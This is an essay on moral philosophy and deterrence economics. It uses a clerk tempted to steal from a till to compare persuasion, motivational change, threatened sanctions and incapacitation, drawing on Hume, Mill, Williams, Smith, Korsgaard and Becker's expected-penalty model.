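# Enforcement and persuasion as ways to stop harmful acts by people who do not share the relevant values

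## What are the ways of stopping a harmful act, and what is it not to share a value?

People prevent harmful acts such as theft, fraud and assault partly by persuasion and partly by enforcement. Persuasion means giving someone reasons meant to convince him that an act is wrong. Enforcement means detecting breaches of a rule and imposing sanctions such as fines or prison. The difference matters mainly when someone does not share the value behind the rule. He may reject an argument against stealing, or accept it without being moved by it, and still not steal because he is afraid of prison.

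A clerk closes up a shop alone on Friday nights. The till holds $800, nobody will count it until Monday, and he wants the money. The owner has four ways to stop him from taking it.

She can try to convince him that taking the money is wrong. She might tell him that the shop barely covers its rent, or ask how he would feel if somebody robbed him. This costs her almost nothing, but it only works if he listens, follows the argument, accepts the conclusion and then holds back because of it. (Most of the philosophical trouble is in the last step.)

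The owner can try to change the clerk's motivation, meaning what he wants or is averse to. An argument may do this, so the method overlaps with persuasion, but so may upbringing, praise, blame and therapy, none of which depends on his accepting a conclusion. If the change fully succeeded, the clerk would have a moral aversion to stealing, meaning that he would dislike that kind of act for its own sake, even when nobody was watching. This method requires that his wants can be changed and that somebody has time to work on them, usually years, so an owner who hired him three weeks ago is relying mostly on how his parents raised him.

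She can threaten to count the till on Saturday morning and call the police if it is short. This would be an attempt at deterrence, which is preventing an act through fear of a penalty. It can work even if he agrees with her about nothing, but he has to understand the threat, believe it, mind the penalty, and have enough self-control on Friday to be influenced by what could happen on Saturday. How much the threat influences him depends on the expected sanction, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by how likely he thinks he is to suffer it.

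An employer can also make it impossible for a clerk to steal, for example by using a safe that will not open until Monday or by taking back his keys. This is called incapacitation, and imprisonment is its best-known form. It does not depend on what the clerk thinks or wants, but the employer has to know beforehand which act to block, have the power to block it, and accept the side effects. Locking the clerk out of the till, for instance, also prevents him from giving customers change.

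Philosophers of coercion have long distinguished between the last two methods. In *Coercion*, Kiener separates physical coercion, which requires only that someone act upon a person, from coercion by threats, in which the person must himself do something to avoid a harm. Most theorists add that a threat has coerced someone only if he complies in order to escape that harm. Kiener's example is a robbery victim who thinks the gun is a fake and hands over his money out of pity. Similarly, the clerk might leave the till alone because he is fond of the owner. The threat would then not be what stopped him, although anyone who only counted thefts would think it was.

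The owner could also pay the clerk a bonus for honest accounts. Kiener defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if he does not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make him better off if he does. The two are similar for present purposes because both rely on things the clerk already wants.

### What moves a person to act

Persuasion may fail at its last step even if the clerk comes to believe that the theft would ruin the owner, because whether that belief stops him seems to depend on whether he minds ruining her. This is an instance of the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that a belief moves a person to act only together with a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of a person who believes that an antibiotic cures a certain infection. That belief will not lead her to take it unless she also thinks she has the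 infection and either wants to be rid of it or judges that she ought to treat it.

The name comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued against the common view that reason and passion conflict and that people are virtuous to the extent that they follow reason. Modern defenders of Hume's position often appeal to "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, so contrary facts count against it, whereas a desire aims at changing the world, so it is no objection to a desire that the world is not yet as the person wants it. If beliefs and desires differ this much, adding more beliefs will not by itself produce a desire.

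Facts can change a desire that someone has only as a means to something else. Alonzo (2007), in *altering desires as ends*, a post on the blog *Atheist Ethicist*, argues that you may be able to reason a person into eating liver and onions by showing him that it serves some other purpose of his, but you cannot reason him into liking the dish. He thinks praise and condemnation can change desires that reasoning cannot, much as rewards and punishments train a pet. A commenter replied that condemnation without supporting reasons hardly ever changes what an adult wants for its own sake, and mostly makes the critic look ignorant or mean. Neither had data. The evidence on changing motives is also a separate matter from the Humean theory, which is about what an argument alone can do.

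The Humean theory is probably the dominant view, but serious opponents, including Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, hold that a moral belief can move someone without a prior desire. Humeans point out that two people may both believe they have a duty to give to famine relief, yet one writes a check and the other feels no inclination to. Their opponents answer that the two must differ in some further belief, or that the second has a stronger competing motive. If the Humeans are right, the shop owner has to appeal to something the clerk already cares about. Otherwise, her argument might be enough to motivate him, and if he stays unmoved, he has failed to grasp something. Hardly anyone now defends the much stronger idea, which J. L. Mackie found in Plato, that whoever truly sees the good will pursue it over every contrary inclination.

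Threats and conscience can both be described in terms of penalties that a person wants to avoid. The standard vocabulary comes from John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863), which identifies two kinds of sanction that give moral rules their hold on people. An external sanction is a penalty that others impose for an act, such as a fine, prison or disapproval. (Mill also included the hope of favor and the fear of God.) An internal sanction is a penalty that a person's own conscience imposes. Mill described it as the pain of violating a duty, a mass of feeling that someone must break through in order to do wrong and will probably meet again afterwards as remorse.

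Morality relies on external sanctions as well as internal ones. The legal economist Steven Shavell (2002), in *Law Versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct*, treats both law and morality as systems of incentives. Law works mainly by threatening penalties, while morality, in his account, works through guilt, which is internal, and other people's disapproval, which is external and depends on somebody finding out. A clerk with no conscience may therefore still be restrained by what the neighbors would think. But if he is sure that nobody will ever know, neither legal penalties nor disapproval will deter him, because only guilt works without detection.

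### Four clerks who might take the money

The same act can come from quite different states of mind. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson imagined an onlooker watching a chess expert open weakly against a novice. The expert may mistakenly think the move is strong, or he may know it is weak and want to be kind. Likewise, "he doesn't share our values" could describe at least four different kinds of clerk who steal from the till.

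One employee is mistaken about the facts. He thinks the insurer will cover the loss, so the owner won't be hurt. He would not knowingly hurt her, so strictly speaking he does share the value and has misapplied it. Persuasion suits his case, which Hume described: "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases." When the owner shows him that the policy does not cover theft by staff, he closes the drawer. A threat or a time lock would also stop him, but it would be a needless burden, since nobody has to change what he cares about.

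She can also draw a rough test from Hume's remark. If the clerk reads the policy and promptly finds another reason why it is acceptable to take the money, his mistake about insurance was probably not why he wanted it.

Another clerk has opposing moral convictions. He knows about the policy and the rent, but he also thinks that the owner has been exploiting her staff for years and that taking $800 back is justice. Stevenson's distinction between two sorts of disagreement applies to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in attitude when their desires cannot all be satisfied. One of Stevenson's examples is a boy named John, who agrees with his mother about the dangers of football but wants to play anyway. Most moral quarrels contain both sorts of disagreement. A union and a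 company arguing over wages may dispute the cost of living and the size of the profits, and settling those points may end the quarrel or leave them as opposed as before. Stevenson concluded that some ethical disputes may have no rational solution.

Persuasion may still work on this clerk, because he cares about justice. If he also believes that nobody should be judge in his own case, the owner can argue that the theft violates that principle. (Stevenson used "Persuasion" more narrowly than this section's opening does, for non-rational ways of moving people with words, and filed the giving of reasons under "Reason".) If argument fails, changing the clerk's convictions may take the kind of pressure that formed them. Mill thought that external sanctions and early impressions could train conscience in almost any direction, toward absurd and mischievous ends as easily as good ones. The threat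 of prison can influence this clerk, since he dislikes prison as much as anyone, but his internal sanction favors the theft. He may feel guilty for leaving the money where it is, so the penalty has to outweigh his conscience as well as his greed. If he is sure enough of his cause, he may act on it and accept the penalty. The time lock works on him as it does on everyone, whatever his convictions.

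Another clerk cares about not stealing but wants something else more, perhaps because he owes money to a man who frightens him or needs drugs by midnight. He feels bad about the theft even as he commits it. Further argument that stealing is wrong won't stop him, because he already agrees. Similarly, Alonzo's addict can be completely convinced that his craving is bad and still want the drug. On that account, reasoning can show the addict that he would satisfy more and stronger desires by staying clean, and that he should take steps to weaken the craving. The other methods look more promising. Treatment might weaken the rival desire. Because the clerk already has some desire not to steal, a fairly small threat might be enough, unless his craving is so strong that he cannot think about Saturday at all. He is also the most likely of the four clerks to welcome the lock, and he might even ask the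 owner to take his keys.

The remaining clerk grants that the theft is wrong and does not care. Philosophers call him an amoralist, someone who judges, or seems to judge, that an act is wrong and is not moved by that at all. They disagree about whether such a person is possible. Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation with it. Internalists can accept the indebted clerk, because they allow that stronger desires can override this motivation and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. They generally say that a clerk who feels no motivation at all either does not understand the word "wrong" or is not sincere, like a convict who fakes remorse in court to get a shorter sentence. Externalists deny the necessary connection. They hold that moral judgments usually do move people, perhaps because of something as deep and common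 as sympathy, but that a person could lack the source of this motivation and still make the judgment.

Internalism and the Humean theory answer different questions, and philosophers combine them in several ways. Michael Smith accepts both, while Russ Shafer-Landau rejects both because he thinks a moral belief can motivate someone on its own but does not always do so. In the shop example, the $800 is still at risk on either view, but an internalist will say that the owner's argument has not yet convinced the amoralist, and an externalist will say that it has convinced the amoralist without motivating them.

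Mill wrote that morality has "no hold but through the external sanctions" over people who lack the feelings of conscience, and that they would be no more obedient to any other moral system than to his own. A threat works on the amoralist if he minds the penalty and expects to suffer it, and a lock works regardless. Trying to give him the missing aversion is at least coherent, though how often anyone succeeds is an empirical question. The owner might also argue to the amoralist that he will lose his job if he steals. That could well work, but it would tell him about an external sanction without showing him that theft is wrong.

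Atheist Ethicist's *Responding to Criticism* (2018) argues that people who are wholly indifferent to being in the wrong are very rare, because wrongdoers nearly always offer excuses, such as that only the insurance company will suffer or that the victim deserved it. Someone who was indifferent would have no need to deny being in the wrong. This is a fair point about the excuses people make to themselves, but it is much weaker for the ones they make aloud, because an amoralist who fears punishment has good reason to tell the property's owner, and later the court, that he thought the insurer would pay.

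## Can an argument move someone who does not care?

The clerk who takes the $800 while granting that theft is wrong already agrees with the owner, so a better argument that theft is wrong would not help her. She has to find something that gives him, in particular, a reason to leave the money in the till. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) argued that she can find it only among the things the clerk already cares about. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant have hoped to find reasons that do not depend on what he cares about.

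### Reasons and existing motives

In *Internal and external reasons* (1981), Williams distinguishes two readings of a sentence like "the clerk has a reason to leave the money alone". On the internal reading, the sentence is true only if leaving it alone would serve one of the clerk's motives. On the external reading, it can be true whatever his motives are. Williams thinks that only internal reasons exist.

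A person's internal reasons can differ from his present urges. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He wants to drink what is in the bottle, but he has no reason to, because that want rests on a false belief. A person can also have a reason without knowing it. Perhaps the clerk hasn't realized that the owner will blame the Saturday assistant, whom the clerk likes. Then he has a reason to leave the money, and somebody only needs to point it out.

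So the test is whether he could come to have the motive by deliberating soundly from the motives he has now. Williams is generous about what this includes. A person's motives may be loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things, and they need not be selfish. Deliberation covers finding means to ends, but also fitting several aims together, deciding which of two matters more, and using one's imagination. Someone who vividly pictures an outcome may lose his desire for it, or acquire a new one. (When the owner asks the clerk how he would feel if somebody robbed him, this is what she is hoping for.)

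In his argument against external reasons, Williams uses the example of Owen Wingrave, a character from Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams asks whether the family could still be right.

Williams says that if something is a reason for acting, people must sometimes be able to act for that reason, and it must then help explain what they do. The truth of the family's claim could never by itself explain why Owen would enlist, since the family thinks the claim is true even while he has no wish to enlist. Owen's belief in the claim could explain it, but a man who believes that family honor is a reason to enlist already has some motive to enlist, and so has an internal reason.

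The case therefore depends on how Owen comes to hold the belief. His family's speeches might persuade him without his deliberating correctly, but that would not show that he had been unreasonable before. Defenders of external reasons need him to reach the belief, and the new motive with it, by deliberating correctly. If he can do that from his existing motives, he had an internal reason all along, and if he can't, he has nothing to deliberate from.

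One reply is that any rational person has a standing desire to do whatever he has reason to do, so Owen's family only need to inform him that he has a reason to enlist. Williams answers that this leaves unexplained what Owen would be believing if he believed them. The only explanation offered is that he would want to enlist if he deliberated rationally, but whether he would is still in doubt.

Williams admits that his own test is vague. He holds that practical reasoning is partly imaginative, and he sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion." A critic could say that this lets almost anything count as deliberation. It also gives the owner some hope, because nobody can say in advance that a given clerk cannot be persuaded. Williams also notes that when people tell a man who claims no interest in his health that he has a reason to take his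 medicine, they often suspect that at some level he does want to be well. The owner may likewise suspect that the clerk cares at some level.

If she loses the bet, she can still truthfully call the clerk selfish or cruel. But according to Williams, she can't add that he is irrational, a charge Williams calls "bluff". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) gives the example of a bank robber who cares about nothing he would achieve by not robbing banks. One can still say that morality demands that he stop, but that demand would rest on other people's reasons for wanting no bank robberies. Blaming him as though he had ignored a reason of his own would involve a kind of fiction.

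### Why the amoralist should listen

Williams returned to the subject in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He asked why the amoralist should stay to hear a proof that everyone has reason to be moral, even if one existed. His model for the amoralist is Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias* who despises philosophy and listens to Socrates only out of condescension or for amusement. Williams also asked what "the professor's justification" will do when such people break down his door and smash his spectacles.

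The natural answer is that the amoralist *ought* to accept the proof, however he reacts to it. Williams asks what "ought" means here. It would be good for the rest of us if the amoralist accepted the proof, but the philosopher hardly meant that. The amoralist may be imprudent to reject it, though that depends on his circumstances. He may also be contradicting himself. Williams borrows an answer to that from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, whose "immoral man" learns that he must give up his immoral conduct, something else he accepts, or his consistency. The man replies that if he has to choose, he'll give up being consistent.

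Williams concludes that philosophers should have asked what to say *about* the amoralist, rather than what to say *to* him. A justification of morality is for people who are already more or less inside ethical life, to reassure them, strengthen them and give them insight. He doesn't consider this trivial, because giving reasons helps hold together a community where most people are disposed to listen to them. The owner's speech about the shop's rent may have no effect on the amoralist and still do some good among the other staff.

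Williams thinks people can have one kind of conversation without sharing any ethical outlook. A common fear of disaster may drive them to negotiate limited cooperation, or at least a promise not to attack each other. But he considers such agreements inherently unstable without some external sanction. So even if the clerk and the owner made an agreement about the till, the owner would still have to count the money.

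Complete amoralists are also rarer than they seem. Williams discussed them earlier in the opening chapter of *Morality* (1972). Pomona College's *Amoralism and Subjectivism* (2022), a set of lecture notes on the book, lists what a complete amoralist has to give up. He can't resent how others treat him, because resentment involves thinking they did something they shouldn't have. He can't admire himself as an especially fine person, or help anyone because that person needs it. A clerk who looks after his mother because she is ill is therefore not a complete amoralist. Williams contrasts someone like him with the psychopath, who cares about nobody.

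This clerk already understands how somebody's need can be a reason to act, but he is capricious about whose need counts. The owner can start by telling him that she has a sick mother too, and that the $800 pays for her nurse. If he shrugs, he is in a way inconsistent, but Williams did not think that pointing this out would be enough to move him. The clerk's sympathies and imagination have to extend further, and he has to acquire some sense of fairness. In the 1985 book, Williams warns against making too much of such limited concern, because almost anyone might feel moved to spare a child on some occasion and still ignore ethical considerations in general.

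The other extreme is someone who cares about nothing. In his 1972 chapter *The amoralist*, Williams says that the question "Why should I do anything?" can express defiance or despair. He doubts that anyone could argue a despairing man into caring about something, and says that what such a man needs is "help, or hope, not reasonings."

### Must a rational person be moved by his own moral judgment?

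In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith tried to show that the amoralist makes a mistake in reasoning. Smith accepted that nobody acts without a desire. He also held that anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational, for instance because of depression, addiction or weakness of will.

Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, sets out Smith's argument. If it is right for people to do something in certain circumstances, then they have a reason to do it. What a person has reason to do is what he would want himself to do if he were fully rational, meaning that he had no false beliefs, had all the relevant true ones, and had deliberated his way to a coherent and unified set of desires. So the clerk who judges that he ought to leave the money believes, in effect, that he would want himself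 to leave it if he were fully rational. If he has no desire to leave it, he fails to want what he thinks he would want if he were fully rational, and Smith calls him irrational because of this incoherence.

Smith also argued from what happens when people change their minds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with abortion. Jones thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. Thomson convinces her that it is permissible, and everyone expects her to stop protesting. According to Smith, externalists can explain why motives follow judgments so reliably only by saying that good people have a general desire to do whatever is right. He objected that a good person cares directly about justice or about her friends, and that someone whose only basic concern was to do the right thing, whatever it turned out to be, would have "a fetish or moral vice".

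Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, an externalist, accepts something close to the picture that Smith found peculiar. On her account, the good person has a desire to be moral, understood broadly as a concern for what is honest, fair, kind and so on. This desire explains how judging that she ought to help leads a person to want to help. It need not be her only concern, she need not think about it while helping, and the desire to help may come to last without it. That seems to answer the charge of fetishism. People usually stop wanting to support a charity when they learn that it has been doing harm, and a background concern to do right is a fairly ordinary explanation.

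David Brink, another externalist, holds that the link between moral judgment and motivation depends on people's psychology, though it might still be a deep fact about them. If nearly everyone has some sympathy for others, moral judgments will move nearly everyone, but they may not move this clerk. Peter Railton, who takes a similar view, concluded that if we want people to take morality seriously, we should ask how to change the way we live so that moral conduct more often serves the ends people actually have.

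Externalists also say that amoralists must be conceptually possible, since we can imagine them. One of their more persuasive examples is a woman who works for twenty years to help the sick and poor, decides that she has done enough, and loses all motivation to continue. She still judges that she ought to continue. She isn't depressed, and it would be odd to say that she has forgotten what "ought" means.

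To fit such cases, some internalists now require only that the judgment be connected in the right way to other judgments that do motivate, such as the woman's own earlier ones or those of her community. This version is easier to believe, but it is little help to the shop owner, because the clerk's judgment could leave him unmoved for the rest of his life as long as his neighbors were moved by theirs.

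Smith's stronger version would not stop the clerk from taking the $800 either. Smith claims only that a rational person has some moral motivation, and someone can be faintly reluctant to steal and still do it. The clerk may also be irrational and, like Nozick's immoral man, quite comfortable being so.

Smith's theory makes moral claims true only if all fully rational beings, whatever they wanted at first, would end up with the same basic desires about what to do. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he concedes that his earlier attempt to establish this failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon", who examine each other's premises and try to bring their own beliefs into balance. One becomes a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they do, and the other comes to think that morality consists of principles people could agree on. Smith could not say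 which of them had reasoned badly without assuming in advance which desires were right. Unless this problem is solved, a clerk could accept Smith's account of what "wrong" means, doubt that all rational beings would agree about the till, and conclude that nothing is wrong in that sense.

### Psychopaths and patients with brain injuries

Evidence from real amoralists might settle the matter. Psychopaths are the obvious candidates, since they show little empathy or remorse and can often talk fluently about right and wrong.

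Most people, including young children, distinguish moral violations, such as hitting someone, from conventional ones, such as talking in class, which would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Some early studies found that psychopaths were worse at this, which suggested that they don't fully understand morality. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tested 109 prison inmates with varying degrees of psychopathy, using a forced-choice version of the task. The format mattered because inmates have an incentive to call everything seriously wrong, which hides whether they can tell the difference. The inmates' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, although some components of the scores did.

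*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared how psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people judged moral dilemmas in which harming someone would produce a greater good. All three groups found harm by direct physical contact less permissible than harm without it, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched that of the other groups. The study measured judgments and not concern, so it is stronger evidence that psychopaths know right from wrong than that they don't care. A meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) found only a weak relationship between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment. These studies are evidence against the view that psychopaths offend mainly because nobody has explained morality to them.

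Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, raise the same question. The philosopher Adina Roskies (2003) called them a "walking counterexample" to internalism. She says they do normally on tests of intelligence and reasoning and make moral judgments that agree with other people's, but have trouble acting on those judgments. Emotionally charged stimuli also don't change how well their skin conducts electricity in the usual way, which Roskies takes as a sign that they lack motivation.

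Critics have questioned nearly every step of this argument. Some say the patients don't have real moral beliefs, or use words like "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong. Others say the patients' moral judgments do motivate them a little. People injured early in life may become violent, while those injured later do not. Perhaps the later group's moral judgments still restrain them, or they are acting out of habit. Roskies herself wrote in 2007 that nobody had yet run the best tests.

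Better tests might not end the argument, because most internalists are making a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. If a psychopath calls theft wrong and feels nothing, internalists can answer that he hasn't really judged it wrong. Externalists will find that answer suspiciously convenient. But they don't need evidence from real psychopaths either, since a merely conceivable amoralist is enough to refute the claim that moral judgment necessarily motivates.

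Jesse Prinz, who treats internalism as a psychological thesis, cites a survey about someone who says that smoking marijuana is wrong but smokes it without guilt and doesn't mind when others do. Most respondents said that this person doesn't really think it is wrong. This is decent evidence about how people use the word "think", but it wouldn't help an employer whose worker had the same attitude to theft. He would behave the same way whether or not she concluded that he really thought theft was wrong.

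### Can reason itself supply the concern?

Williams's argument leaves open the possibility that every rational agent has some motive just by being rational. A sound argument could then start from that motive and move anyone, including the clerk. Kant believed that the demands of morality work like this. Williams accepted that such a view would not need external reasons and called it a limiting case of his own, so he had to show that no such motive exists.

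Williams begins with a modern version of the argument. Any agent needs freedom to pursue his aims, so he must object when others interfere with him. To be consistent, he must object under a general rule, which also forbids him to interfere with them. Williams asks why the agent has to make any rule. The clerk doesn't want people taking his wages and will try to stop them, but that doesn't mean he is legislating for everybody. If he were a lawmaker, his silence might count as permission to rob him, but he isn't one. Williams quotes the egoist Max Stirner, who says of a tiger that attacks him, "I defend against him not my right, but myself."

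A deeper version of the argument, closer to Kant's own, starts from a rational agent's ability to stand back from his desires and ask whether to act on them. When he does so, he seems to take a neutral position, from which his own desires matter no more than anyone else's. Williams grants this for questions of fact. If the clerk asks whether strontium is a metal, the question isn't about him, and the evidence that should persuade him should persuade anyone. But the question "what shall I do?" is about him. When he stands back from his desires, he is still the person who has them and who will act. Reflection alone does not make him care about bringing everyone's interests into harmony.

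Paul Seabright, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, did not accept the contrast. Someone who stands back from his perceptions is still the person who has them, yet Williams agrees that such a person should assess them impartially. A Kantian can say that impartiality is part of all reasoning, whether about facts or about action. This is a fair objection to the way Williams put the contrast, but he also makes the better point that beliefs aim at truth. If two people contradict each other about strontium, at least one of them is mistaken, but if they want the same $800, neither has to be mistaken about anything.

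In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued by analogy with prudence. The clerk goes to the dentist today to prevent a toothache next year, even though that toothache doesn't hurt now. Nagel thought he does this because he sees the later parts of his life as just as real as the present. Likewise, Nagel argued, he should see himself as one person among others who are equally real, and count their pain as a reason to act. But the clerk can agree that the owner is entirely real and still care only about pain he will feel himself, which includes next year's toothache but not her pain.

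Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) contains a more elaborate attempt. A reflective agent has to endorse some of his impulses as reasons before he can act on them. Korsgaard argues that in doing so he values his own humanity, and that he can't then consistently deny the value of anyone else's. She thinks that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, so a stranger's cry of "stop" gives the hearer a reason. The step from valuing his own humanity to valuing a stranger's is doubtful. The clerk can understand that the owner has a reason to want him to stop, and Korsgaard still has to show that the owner's reason is therefore also his.

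Smith has also made a new argument, which starts from an analogy with parasites. A parasite lives off a host, so one can rank parasites by how well they do that without making any moral assumptions. Agents form beliefs and act on them to satisfy their desires, so one can rank agents too. The best agents would reliably do what they had most reason to do, in any circumstances. They would be less reliable if their present and future desires conflicted, or if other people got in their way. Smith proposes that an ideal agent must therefore want everyone to have the abilities that agents need, and must want not to interfere with anyone, including their own future self. If so, everyone has some reason, whatever their own desires, to help others and not interfere with them. Smith defends two moral principles on this basis in *The Ethics of Agency* (2025).

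The extension to other people looks weak. The clerk's plans are safer if others don't interfere with him, but his own restraint mainly protects the owner. Smith closes the gap by specifying that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, who all have the same cooperative desires. The clerk could reasonably object that this assumption is what brings morality into the argument. Smith also defers arguing that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one. Even if that argument succeeded, the clerk may not mind falling short of the ideal if it makes him richer.

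Responding to Korsgaard in 1999, Allan Gibbard described someone who would remain unmoved if all such arguments failed: an "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty, whose overriding aim is to make other people suffer. This Caligula has his facts right, and his aims are consistent with one another. Sharon Street, who thinks that a person's reasons depend on what he values, accepted in 2009 that he would have reason to torture people, but stressed how unlike a real human being he would be. The historical Caligula presumably wanted to be safe and admired, and an adviser could have appealed to those desires. An adviser to the ideally coherent Caligula would have no premise to argue from. Other people would still have strong reason to stop him, and could do so by locking him up.

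In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, argued more generally that because minds are physical systems, for any argument that convinces one mind, there could be another that rejects it. He applies this to logic and arithmetic as well as ethics, and does not conclude that nothing is true or right. His argument therefore doesn't refute Kant, who could say that the mind that disagrees is irrational. Gibbard's Caligula is a harder case for the Kantian because he seems to make no mistake.

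### Learning that others have reason to punish

Alonzo Fyfe, who writes the blog Atheist Ethicist, offered a more modest answer to Smith in 2018. His example is a man who agrees, after a discussion, that he ought to give a tenth of what he earns to famine relief, then adds that he doesn't care. Smith thinks this is so odd that there must be a necessary link between the judgment and some motivation. Fyfe explains the oddness without assuming such a link. On his theory, desirism, an act is obligatory if a person with good desires and no bad ones would do it. Good desires are those that people generally have reason to promote in everyone, and bad desires are those they have reason to inhibit.

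So when the clerk agrees that stealing the $800 is wrong, he is agreeing that people generally have many strong reasons to condemn, and perhaps to punish, people like him. Most people dislike condemnation and punishment, so this gives them a motive not to steal even if they care nothing for the owner. Fyfe acknowledges that this motive is neither kindness nor a desire to do right. A being that was indifferent to others' opinion and powerful enough to have nothing to fear from them would not have it.

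The explanation is plausible for ordinary life, but it turns the moral argument into information about external sanctions. That information is a weak threat, because the clerk has to believe that people will punish him, not just that they have reason to. If he is sure that nobody will find out, he can agree that they have reason to punish him and still expect no penalty. Fyfe accepts this but insists that the theft would still be wrong, because people would have reason to condemn someone like that even if they never learned what he had done.

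Fyfe thinks one other motive could restrain the secret thief. He might want to be the kind of person whom people have reason to praise, or hate being the kind they have reason to condemn. This motive works without detection, because he would still be the kind people have reason to condemn even if nobody caught him. It is close to what Mill called an internal sanction. But a clerk who has this motive does care about what kind of person he is, even if he does not care about the owner. A clerk without it could, in Fyfe's words, steal "without the least bit of hesitation" once he was confident that nobody would catch him.

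## How does a threatened sanction stop someone, and how large must it be?

A clerk who doesn't mind being the kind of person others have reason to condemn may still mind losing money, so the owner can try to make stealing leave him worse off. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of how large a penalty this takes. His essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offense if he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. On this view, a thief may have the same basic motives as anyone else and differ only in what he stands to gain or lose.

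### The condition for deterrence

Suppose that the theft is worth *b* dollars to the clerk. He thinks the owner has a chance *p* of catching him, and that he would then have to pay a fine of *f*. In Becker's version the thief keeps his gain either way, so he ends up with *b* if he gets away with it and with *b* − *f* if he doesn't. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances gives

(1 − *p*)*b* + *p*(*b* − *f*) = *b* − *pf*.

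If the clerk is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about this average, he steals when it is above zero and holds back when *b* < *pf*. The right-hand side is the expected sanction. (If he also has to return the money when the owner catches him, the condition is (1 − *p*)*b* < *pf*. That is slightly easier to meet, but the difference is small when *p* is small.)

Most people also have a conscience. Let *g* be the internal sanction, the amount of money that would just make up for the guilt. It has no *p* in front of it because the clerk would feel guilty whether or not anybody found out. He then holds back when

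*b* < *pf* + *g*.

For the clerk who doesn't care, *g* is zero, and the external sanction has to do all the work.

In a 2016 post on Atheist Ethicist, Alonzo Fyfe gave the example of a thief who faces a $1,000 fine and thinks he has a 5% chance of having to pay it. His expected loss from the fine is $50, so the threat will not stop a theft worth $60. To stop it, the fine would have to be more than $1,200, which is $60 divided by 0.05. The other figures below, including those for the $800 in the till, are calculated the same way.

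| Chance of getting caught, as the thief sees it | What a $1,000 fine is worth | To stop a $60 theft, the fine must exceed | To stop an $800 theft, the fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 | $1,200 | $16,000 |
| 1% | $10 | $6,000 | $80,000 |
| 0.1% | $1 | $60,000 | $800,000 |
| 0 | $0 | no fine is enough | no fine is enough |

In the last row, *pf* is zero however large *f* is, and only *g* could deter him. Fyfe contrasts him with a person who wouldn't commit the theft even if somebody paid her $1,000, so the chance of getting caught is irrelevant to her. A much weaker conscience can matter too. If the thief's guilt would feel as bad as losing just $15, the original fine is enough, because $50 and $15 together exceed $60. So a penalty that keeps nearly all of a shop's staff honest may be too small to deter the one employee who feels no guilt.

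If the clerk steals every week, his risk of being caught at least once adds up, but he also collects $60 each time, so each theft is as worthwhile to him as the first. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gave the chance of at least one conviction in *n* offenses as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of conviction for each offense. At 5% per theft, a weekly thief is more likely than not to be caught within 14 weeks. Stigler pointed out that this kind of rising risk gives criminals a reason to steal rarely and take a lot each time.

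### Why penalties cannot simply be raised

Catching more thieves takes police, courts and investigators, while raising a fine costs the state almost nothing. If offenders cared only about *pf*, the state could halve the chance of conviction, double the fine, deter as many people as before and save money. Becker reasoned that it could keep doing this until it caught hardly anyone and imposed ruinous fines on those it did catch. He thought the savings might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals so severely and convicted so few.

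One obstacle is limited wealth. A court can't take more than everything an offender owns, though Stigler thought seizing it all might cost little more than collecting a moderate fine. Legal economists such as Shavell call people who cannot pay for the harm they do "judgment-proof". Suppose the clerk owns $3,000. At a 1% risk, his expected loss from even the largest collectible fine is $30, so he will take the $60. Fines can deter him only if *p* is greater than *b* divided by his wealth, which is 2% for the $60 theft and about 27% for the full $800. For comparison, police often clear fewer than 15% of property crimes, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funds criminal justice research.

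Prison is a threat even to people with no money. Becker measured the cost of a prison sentence to the prisoner in money, by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value he places on his lost freedom and consumption. The same sentence therefore tends to cost a well-paid person more than a poor one. Prison also costs everyone else more than a fine does, because a prison needs guards, buildings and food, whereas a fine moves money from one person to another.

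Stigler objected to very heavy penalties because they leave nothing in reserve for worse crimes. If a thief will lose his hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000, and if the state executes people for minor assaults, an attacker risks nothing more by killing his victim. Likewise, a clerk who faces ruin for taking $60 from the till has no more to lose by emptying it. The penalty for a small theft therefore has to stay well below the penalty for a large one, which can't exceed what the offender has to lose. This is awkward for the owner, because she is often least likely to notice small thefts.

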